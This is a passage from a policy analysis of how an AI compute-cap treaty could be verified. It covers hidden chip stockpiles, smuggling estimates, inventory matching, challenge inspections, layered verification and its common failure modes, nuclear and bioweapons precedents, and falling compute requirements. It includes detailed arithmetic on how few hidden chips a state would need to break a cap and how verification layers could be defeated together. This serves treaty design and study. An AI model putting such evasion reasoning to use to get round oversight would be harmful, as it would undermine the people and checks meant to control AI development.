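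**Chips legally sold but never registered** are by far the largest group. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, leaving about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Epoch AI also estimates the holdings of the American developer xAI and the legal purchases of Chinese customers. Subtracting these leaves roughly four million H100-equivalents, six times its median estimate of smuggled chips. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of who owns them. It does not model smuggled chips separately in its ownership data, so this remainder presumably includes them.

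Most owners of unaccounted-for chips are probably not hiding anything, and many would answer if their government asked. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its sales records may not identify the final owner. In 2025 CNAS was still recommending that the US government require companies to report exports of controlled chips and later changes of ownership.

**Chips that a state makes itself.** These never cross a border, so a rival cannot count them in customs data. Analysts disagree widely about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. You and colleagues collected these figures for its 2025 output:

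| Source | Chips produced in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 of the newer model alone |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made without foreign parts. You et al. mostly follow SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimate 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because at the same assumed chip speeds, Bernstein's figures would give about 390,000, and the Commerce Department's would give 150,000 even if every chip were the newer model. These estimates of a single year's output differ by more than half the median estimate of all smuggling.

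The uncertainty about Huawei matters much more for China's total than for the world's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A Chinese verifier would face a similar problem with Google's and Amazon's own chips, because neither company fully discloses how many there are.

### Smuggling is not the same as hiding chips from a treaty

The smuggling figures show how hard it has been to track chips that one government wanted to keep from another. After years of investigation, the highest figure is still more than five times the lowest. On-site inspections do not always help either. Epoch AI's list includes an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

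But weak enforcement explains part of the failure. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the US agency that enforces export controls had $55 million a year for that work. A treaty with its own inspectors, a register and monitored factories could keep better track of new chips. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

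A smuggling estimate cannot be used as the size of a hidden stockpile, because different people would be hiding the chips for different reasons. Smugglers hide chips from American officials, but once the chips are in China, dealers want customers to find them. A state breaking a treaty would hide chips from inspectors and could forbid any advertising. It would also have no particular reason to choose smuggled chips for its stockpile, and might declare all 660,000 H100-equivalents while hiding chips it had bought legally or made itself.

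Smuggling also rises and falls with export rules. It grew in 2025 partly because the United States restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that in November 2026 the US government introduced licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Even if these measures reduce smuggling, they will not remove the chips already in China or change its government's willingness to declare them.

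Smuggling estimates also cover only China, not the United States. American companies can buy the best chips legally, so there is no comparable American black market to study. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and Chinese negotiators would have to rely on company accounts, customs records and their own intelligence to estimate how much of that capacity it might leave out of an inventory.

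## Can an agreement cope with a hidden stockpile of chips?

Inspectors who record every AI chip leaving a factory from the day an agreement begins will miss any hidden stockpile of chips made earlier. The number of hidden chips is the number ever made, minus those that owners have declared and those that no longer exist. Monitoring new production keeps this number from growing but does not reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for existing chips will become unworkable sooner than the other verification tasks. They conclude that this search determines whether verification succeeds.

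A hidden stockpile remains dangerous even as chip production grows. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which stays the same while their share of the world's stock falls. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a hidden stockpile that starts at 3% of it will make up 1.2% after one year and 0.4% after two.

Shavit accepted that governments might never find some of the chips already sold. Because sampling misses a training run that uses only unmonitored chips, Shavit concluded that such chips, including consumer chips used inefficiently for training, set an implicit lower limit on the size of run that the system can verifiably detect. Shavit did not calculate this limit, but for a stockpile of data-centre chips it is roughly

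H_min = N × a × u × T,

where N is the number of hidden H100-equivalents, a the peak speed of an H100 (about 10^15 operations a second), u the share of that speed reached in practice, and T the time the violator is willing to wait, in seconds. At 40% of peak speed, 660,000 hidden chips could perform 8.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Sampling the other chips could not rule out any run smaller than that, and the highest ceiling in the draft treaties is only 10^27. The figure of 660,000 is Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, about as much capacity as the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025. It serves here only as an example of a possible stockpile.

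### How quickly hidden chips could break a cap

The same formula gives the time a hidden stockpile would need to reach a cap. For 660,000 chips and a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it is

10^26 / (660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 379,000 seconds, or 4.4 days.

If a state hid 1% of a world stock of 22 million chips, its 220,000 chips would take about 13 days. With a stock of 40 million, the hidden 1% would be 400,000 chips and would take about a week.

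These times assume that all the chips work, that their owner can power, cool and connect them, and that the staff, code and data are ready. At the power use Parshall assumes, 660,000 H100s would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, which would be very hard to hide in one place, so a violator might use only some of them or spread them over many sites. A tenth of the chips would take 44 days to reach a cap of 10^26, or 88 if spreading them out halved their efficiency. Inspectors would have to find the chips before then to keep the violator under the cap.

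The formula implies that 660,000 chips would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour, and 220,000 would reach it in about three hours. Nobody could usefully organise so short a run on so many chips, so it makes more sense to ask how few chips could reach the cap in a longer run.

| Cap, FLOP | Hidden chips needed for a 30-day run | Hidden chips needed for a year-long run | Chips for the 30-day run as a share of 22 million |
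|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 965 | 79 | 0.004% |
| 10^25 | 9,650 | 793 | 0.04% |
| 10^26 | 96,500 | 7,930 | 0.4% |
| 10^27 | 965,000 | 79,300 | 4.4% |

To rule out a year-long run of 10^24, inspectors would have to account for 99.9996% of the world's chips. The table may understate the difficulty. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 in 12 days, compared with 29 days in the table, because they assume that the violator uses faster 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed.

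### Counting and collecting existing chips

The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, record it in a register and bring it into a declared facility. The register would list each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

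An appendix to the draft sets out a more gradual timetable. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, rather than the 120 days in the treaty text. Starting with the largest clusters would quickly cover most of the world's chips, since a few facilities hold most of them. But a cluster of just under 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about three days, a week before its deadline. One of just under 1,000 could do so in a month, more than two months before its deadline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach might also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

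Each government would search its own territory while foreign inspectors watched. This should work reasonably well for chips held by companies and universities, which a government can compel to report. It would work much less well if the government itself were hiding chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that collecting chips this way may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines its own search. In 2025 they thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they recognised what advanced AI could mean for their power. A government that expected an agreement could set chips aside during the negotiations, before it had any duty to declare them.

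### Matching the count with sales and factory records

Inspectors could compare the number of chips each country declares with the number its buyers received. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might check only a sample of the records to protect commercial secrets.

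Factory records could provide a second count of the chips. TSMC knows how many AI chips it has packaged, and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory know how much they have shipped. Customs records show the chips that crossed a border openly. A single government would find it hard to falsify all these records, because the companies are in several countries. The Chinese government would have more control over the records of chips that Chinese companies make at home.

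Records show who owns chips more often than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities of only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a full search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

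The true upper limit could be higher if a government and its companies cheat together. A company with a million chips on record could move some to a secret site and claim they were still in its usual data centres. Inspectors would discover this only by checking serial numbers in the racks. Some chips will also be unaccounted for because honest owners lost paperwork, went bankrupt or resold equipment informally. If these made up 1% of the world's chips, inspectors could not tell whether those 220,000 chips were lost or hidden.

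### How the nuclear agency checked South Africa's past

The IAEA had to check a past inventory in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons. The government ordered their destruction in 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. By the time its safeguards agreement took effect that September, technicians had removed the highly enriched uranium from the weapons and melted it down. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, recalled in an interview with PNNL, an American government laboratory, that South Africa simply presented hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium as its initial inventory. The president did not publicly reveal the weapons programme until March 1993.

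Perricos explained that, after its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the agency thought it had to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors made 22 trips to South Africa in under two years and carried out more than 150 inspections of individual sites. A special team tried to work out how much weapons material the country could have produced.

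Enrichment separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium but does not create or destroy it, so the team checked whether the amount that entered each plant equalled the amount in the product and the waste, apart from losses. At first the figures did not balance for either of South Africa's two enrichment plants. For the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material, the team examined many thousands of operating and shutdown records, along with technical reports on chemical losses. This reduced the discrepancy to within the normal uncertainty of such data.

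South Africa cooperated throughout. The IAEA reported in 1992 that its team had visited every site it had asked to see, including disused ones, and had received a detailed account of past production and transfers. But South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents, and its weapons builders had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium they used, so the agency worded its conclusions carefully. It said it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have made. In September 1993 it had still not resolved the discrepancy at the other plant, which it considered a lower priority.

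Inspectors reconstructed South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme well enough to satisfy other governments, but a hidden stockpile of chips would differ in several ways. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, whereas a state with hidden chips would obstruct the search. An enrichment plant leaves waste that helps inspectors calculate its past output, but a data centre leaves no comparable evidence of how many chips its owner has bought. Chip inspectors would also have a smaller margin for error. The 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for one bomb were several per cent of South Africa's stock, while 0.4% of the world's chips would be enough for a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP. One advantage for chip inspectors is that chips, unlike uranium, carry serial numbers.

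### Amnesty and purchase

Owners may come forward if governments pay them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who keep them in a monitored facility. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $20 billion. Owners who bought smuggled chips might want more, since Epoch AI reports that these can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Paying that much would raise the total to $30–40 billion, which two large governments could afford.

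If owners of hidden chips feared punishment, an amnesty would help persuade them to come forward. Because selling smuggled chips is legal in China, the amnesty would have to come mainly from the United States, which can put foreign companies on its trade blacklist. Owners who came forward could also name their suppliers and lead investigators to other buyers.

Scher and colleagues rate payment for chips as very useful when a government is looking for clusters of about 16 to 100 chips on its own territory, but only somewhat useful for reassuring a rival. A government keeping chips for a secret training run would not give them up for money. It could even hand over its oldest chips to appear cooperative and keep the best ones.

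### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site where one party suspects another of a violation. The MIRI draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an Executive Council would have to approve them. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would need consensus for any proactive decision. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either country could veto a visit to its own territory. The inspections would be useless against the two main parties unless negotiators excluded such a veto.

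Inspectors cannot use satellites or electricity records to find chips in storage, because the chips use no power and give off no heat. Scher and Thiergart write that lost or stolen chips would also be hard to find because they look much like other computers from a distance.

Short-notice visits work best against large stockpiles. A month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 12,000 servers with eight chips each, and a violator could hardly remove them all before inspectors arrived. A 10^24 FLOP run of the same length would need only about 120 servers, which a few lorries could take away overnight.

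### Waiting for old chips to fail or become obsolete

Shavit suggested that older chips might gradually matter less because of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to improve. Scher and Thiergart expect newly made chips to take more than a year to displace existing ones as a large part of the world's computing capacity. Both points concern how old chips compare with new ones, but an H100 that still works in ten years will perform as many operations per second as it does today, so it will be just as useful for breaking a fixed cap. Better algorithms could let its owner train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If the agreement also restricted production of new chips, old ones would become obsolete more slowly.

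Physical failure reduces a stockpile, but neither argument is based on measured chip lifetimes. The table therefore uses several failure rates for a stockpile that starts with 660,000 chips and receives no replacements.

| Chips failing each year | Chips left after five years | Time they would need for 10^26 FLOP | Years until too few remain for a 30-day run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 511,000 | 5.7 days | 127 |
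| 10% | 390,000 | 7.4 days | 62 |
| 20% | 216,000 | 13 days | 29 |
| 30% | 111,000 | 26 days | 18 |

Even if 30% of the chips failed every year, those left after five years could still break a cap of 10^26 within a month. Chips kept in storage would probably last longer than chips in constant use. Waiting for the chips to fail is therefore a poor remedy for a large stockpile, unless the cap is very high or the agreement is meant to last for decades.

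A state could also hide more chips by falsely claiming that they had failed. If inspectors accepted unproven claims that 5% of China's 2.2 million H100-equivalents broke each year, China could remove 110,000 working chips from the register in the first year, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 26 days. The MIRI draft would prevent this by counting every broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. It would also forbid owners to salvage or resell parts without permission.

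### A small stockpile beside a large one

A hidden stockpile may give its owner little advantage if the other side has many more chips and could quickly return them to training. The United States had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if its share of the world's stock matched its share of recent sales. If China trained secretly on 660,000 for a year, the United States could match that computing in about 15 days. Knowing this, the Chinese government would have less to gain from cheating, and a lower probability of detection might be enough to deter it.

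This reasoning is less reassuring for China. If the United States hid 1% of its chips, China could match a year of computing on those hidden chips in about 26 days by using all of its own chips. If the United States hid 14%, the hidden chips would equal China's entire stock.

A country can catch up only if it learns of the violation in time, and it may not. Its chips must also be ready for use. If the agreement had divided them into small groups with slow connections, technicians would first have to reconnect them. The comparison also covers only computing power. A secret project might have discovered better training methods, which the other country would have to find for itself.

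Keeping the declared chips in working order is risky because either country could leave the agreement and start a large training run within days. Scher and colleagues also consider decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. But if the declared chips were gone, a hidden stockpile of 660,000 could be the largest anywhere, and no rival would have the means to catch up. Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips remain in use, mainly to preserve the benefits of current AI models.

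The value of a large reserve of chips for catching up with a cheater also depends on why the parties want a cap. If each mainly fears falling behind the other, being able to catch up quickly removes much of the danger. If they mainly fear losing control of a very powerful model, a rival that responded to a secret training run with one of its own would add to the danger.

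## Do several imperfect checks add up to a reliable one?

Verifiers would probably use several checks at once, because no single check covers both declared data centres and hidden chips well. Harack and colleagues write that all verification tools are imperfect, so states will often have to combine them to offset their weaknesses. Combining tools helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons, but much less if one trick defeats them all.

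### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues have worked out the most detailed combination. They group the main checks into six layers of similar checks. The checks in each layer together cover the Verifier's whole task, from confirming declared work to ruling out secret data centres.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness | Use against chips missing from the inventory |
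|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | The AI chip logs its own work | Untrusted suppliers, unsolved technical problems | New chips could refuse to run unless declared |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | None directly; inspectors would trace each chip's owners |
| Analog sensors | Power use does not match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, margins of error | None directly; inspectors would trace each chip's owners |
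| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Builders, suppliers or staff could report a secret site |
| Interviews | Employees give it away by accident | Accomplices may lie well | Useful if inspectors can meet the right people |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking expose it | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Works without the Prover's consent |

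Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent" and say that each, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. They also warn that the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and that the effectiveness of the three human layers is unclear. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on technical layers that a skilled state could probably evade and human layers whose reliability is unclear.

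The technical layers also overlap. Taps that engineers could add without redesigning the hardware around the chips would capture only part of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues think such taps might be more useful as a supplement to re-running declared work than as an independent guarantee. The sensor layer also relies on re-running work, so a Prover that could defeat that check would weaken both layers.

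### The arithmetic of redundancy

If six checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. The combined chance of detection is then 98.4%, which is enough to deter a state whose gain from cheating is less than 63 times its loss if caught.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a single cause defeats all six. If c is the chance of this common cause, n the number of checks and p the chance that each one works when the common cause is absent, the combined chance of detection is

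P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

With these numbers, the chance of detection falls from 98.4% to 79%. The checks would then deter only a state whose gain from cheating was less than 3.7 times its loss if caught.

Adding more checks barely helps. A seventh would raise the combined chance from 78.8% to 79.4%, and a hundred would not raise it above 80%. With six checks, halving the chance of a common cause would raise the combined chance to 88.6%. To reach Shavit's target of 90% with six checks, the Verifier would have to keep the chance of a common cause below about 8.6%.

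Nobody has measured the chance that a government could get around every check in an AI agreement at once. It would be hard to measure because the government would be deliberately looking for a way, so engineers couldn't estimate it the way they learn how often sensors break, by testing a thousand of them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the verification system so that outsiders can test it, and keeping others secret so that a violator can't be sure it has evaded every check.

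### What could defeat several layers at once

A false initial inventory is the most obvious reason the checks could all fail together. If a state leaves 100,000 older chips out of its declaration, all three technical layers may miss them. The wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows how uncertain the starting count could be.

A secret facility would have the same effect, and its employees might not appear on any list of people to interview. For such a site, the Verifier might have only the three human layers. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting the violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. A 20% chance that the state could silence everyone involved would reduce this to 70%.

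A government that controls all the staff can simultaneously weaken the checks that rely on people. It can watch potential whistleblowers, coach the people inspectors interview, and make it dangerous to meet a foreign spy.

A compromised chip supplier could affect both the on-chip and off-chip layers. A back door might falsify the chip's own logs and also corrupt the Verifier's tests, since the Verifier may have to re-run declared work on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on hardware the Verifier trusts, or imitating the suspect chip in software. One of their interviewees warned that imitation would take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples. Both off-chip layers would probably also need trusted clusters, and a hidden flaw in those clusters could spoil both sets of results.

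Connections between layers can also help the Verifier. To defeat a technical layer, a state needs accomplices, and any of them might reveal the violation. An interviewee with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state that hid a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that can build one. These effects are strongest when the violation requires tampering with monitored equipment, because keeping undeclared chips in a warehouse takes far fewer people.

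### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects employ enough people to make leaks plausible. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

If each person had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing a violation in a given year, a project with 287 people would have a 25% chance of exposure that year. For 1,254 people the chance would be 71%, and for 30 people it would be 3%. A violator therefore has good reason to keep the group small and tell most of its members very little. As AI models take over more engineering and research, the violator may also need fewer people. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of training AI models to report violations,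 but point out that a violator could remove this behaviour.

They also describe how a whistleblower programme might work in a country whose government is the violator. The Prover would have to send relevant employees regularly to a building secured by the Verifier, because ordinary encrypted messages would not protect an employee whose computer has a back door or whose desk is in view of a camera. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer one could not reveal a whistleblower to the Prover. Employees would use a computer supervised by both sides to check the parts of the Prover's declaration that they knew about. The Verifier could offer money or asylum to anyone who exposed a violation.

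The programme depends on the right people coming. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, two large companies in the AI supply chain, each have around 100,000 employees, most of whom could not attend. The Prover could also send impostors or leave out the people who know about a violation. The Verifier might notice gaps by studying publications and social media, and in some fields might know most of the relevant specialists. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. But people working at a secret site under military discipline may have no public profile.

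Whistleblowing works in other fields. Tips contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines by the SEC, the American financial regulator, in 2023. But in those cases the government rewarded people for reporting companies. Under an AI treaty, employees might have to report their own government to a foreign rival, which many would see as treason.

Interviews have similar limits. Several people telling the same lie may contradict each other, especially if inspectors question them separately about details. But the Prover can restrict questions to protect its secrets, and no existing lie detector is reliable enough to show whether they are lying. Baker and colleagues advise against developing a better one, because governments could abuse it.

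### What exposed secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how long a large workforce can keep a secret. In the 1970s, the Soviet government joined the treaty banning such weapons while secretly expanding its work on them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed around 30,000 people. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, about 15 years after the organisation's creation.

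This history suggests that an exposure rate of 0.1% per person per year may be far too high. One senior defector from an organisation of 30,000 people over 15 years is about one per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,254 people would have a 0.3% chance of exposure in a year. The comparison is crude because the workforce was smaller at first and many employees knew little about the weapons. Soviet citizens also had no whistleblower programme and could rarely travel abroad. Still, the number of people in a project is a poor guide to the chance of a leak when the state controls their lives.

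Inspectors and intelligence agencies both failed to detect Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began a large effort to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to separate isotopes. Foreign agencies knew that Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons but missed the calutrons, partly because they did not expect anyone to revive a method from the 1940s. The work stayed secret for about nine years and was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. A defector described it, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. Those inspectors were backed by a military victory and a United Nations mandate, which verifiers of an AI agreement would not have.

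The opposite error occurred in October 2002, when an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and found no such weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted the nuclear programme.

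The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended mainly on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had interviewed him and passed on his reports, which American analysts had little chance to check. He later admitted he had made up the story. Many separate reports looked like strong evidence, but they shared a source. A shared source of error can therefore produce false alarms as well as missed violations.

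Even independent checks raise more false alarms when there are more of them. If each of six layers has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an innocent state, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. The Verifier could wait until at least two layers reported a violation, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 3.3%. But if each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a real violation, this would lower the combined chance of catching one from 98.4% to 89%. Both results again assume that the layers are independent, and two layers that both relied on Curveball would have agreed on the same false accusation.

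These cases are a small and biased sample because they exclude any programme that was never exposed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, reviews the record more systematically and finds that early IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, whereas the later, stricter systems have had no known major failures. Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed. Part of the improvement in nuclear safeguards came from intelligence. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

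### How accurately can intelligence agencies count?

Intelligence matters most where inspectors have no declared site to visit. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 study by the US National Academies, draws the same distinction for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could verify declared stockpiles at declared sites with high confidence, but a state might still have kept some weapons back or made more in secret.

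In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer states that agencies have historically accounted for covert assets such as tanks and warheads "to within a 15% median error". Clymer mentions the figure in passing, without listing cases or showing a calculation, so it is unsupported as it stands. It is unclear which agencies and arsenals it covers, how Clymer knows the true numbers, or whether the agencies made their estimates before or after the secrets came out.

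Historical evidence only loosely supports the idea that several imperfect checks add up to a reliable one. An article on the political science website Good Authority describes research comparing how accurately American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The Americans did best, followed by the British, and the article calls the Western record "remarkably good". But tracking whether a country is acquiring nuclear technology is a different task from counting its weapons. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. If Mikhailov was right, analysts who knew the arsenal existed had still missed about 27% of it.

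Even if the median error really were 15%, that would be too large for an AI agreement. Half of all estimates would be further off than that, and if the errors followed a bell curve, one in ten would be wrong by more than 37%. If an agency estimated that China had 2.2 million H100-equivalents and China declared 2.09 million, the 5% gap would be well within the normal error. The agency could not tell whether China had hidden 110,000 chips, enough to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a month. Clymer expects compute to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that outsiders would notice if China diverted 5% of its compute to secret data centres.

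The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much more optimistic figure. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has carried out such a search. Most chips are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide, and investigators would look for the rest using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

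The post also applies the 1.5% figure to both the world's chips and China's, although the world's stock is about ten times larger. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock was about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of what China had. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. If China hid 1.5% of its own chips, those 33,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly three months for the same run.

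Agencies have not yet built much of the capability that such estimates would require. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another country's AI compute without its cooperation. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show roughly what a rival has invested in chips and power, but not to give reliable details of what its computers are doing.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and widely available but also flood agencies with false information. Human sources would then become more important. But AI could also help a government predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make it harder for them to meet those sources safely.

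## Does a cap on computation keep its meaning as algorithms improve?

Even if the checks worked perfectly and nobody could secretly train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the agreement would still fail if a smaller run could produce the kind of model the parties wanted to prevent. Baker and colleagues separate this problem from verification, writing that "determining which technical rules actually achieve policy objectives remains challenging".

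Harack and colleagues intend their proposed equipment to work even if algorithms improve rapidly. It could check compliance with whatever cap the parties chose, but the parties would have to keep revising that cap as algorithms improved.

Proposals for a cap have assumed from the start that models trained with more compute are more capable. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early plan for a moratorium on large training runs, stated that compute had to remain "a strong proxy" for how advanced a model is, and warned that more efficient algorithms could overturn this assumption. Scher and Thiergart wrote that algorithmic progress could also make verification much harder.

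### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so they need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

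C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k how much capability rises with compute, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

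e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual reduction, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

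If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP would after two years match the capability of an earlier run of 10^26. To hold capability fixed, the parties would have to lower the cap by a factor of 36, and Shavit's formula would then require about 36 times as many chip inspections. With 22 million H100-equivalents in the world, inspections would rise from 17,000 a year to about 600,000. If the stock of chips also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would rise to about four million.

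A hidden stockpile of chips would also become more dangerous. A violator would need about 2,700 chips for a month-long training run, down from 96,500, or about 220 for a year-long run.

| Annual reduction in compute needed | Run that matches an old 10^26 run after two years, FLOP | Increase in inspections, with the same stock of chips | Years until 16 H100s could match the old run in a year of training |
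|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9-fold | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 36-fold | 3.3 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 400-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 2,500-fold | 1.5 |

In the last row, inspectors would have to make almost two inspections a year for every chip in the world. The last column matters because the MIRI draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. It is also the least certain, since it assumes that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they had too little data to test it.

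### Capable models below 10^26

Anthropic has provided evidence that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would already miss many of its capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set performance records. Two of the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP, so they would have allowed all of these models.

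Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some capable models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), also reports that since June the company has recommended 10^25 FLOPs as the threshold for regulating large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

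The disclosure prompted users of the forum LessWrong to discuss treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes training after the initial stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10^26. Nesov also argued that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody in the thread knew.

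### What a training cap counts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this second stage.

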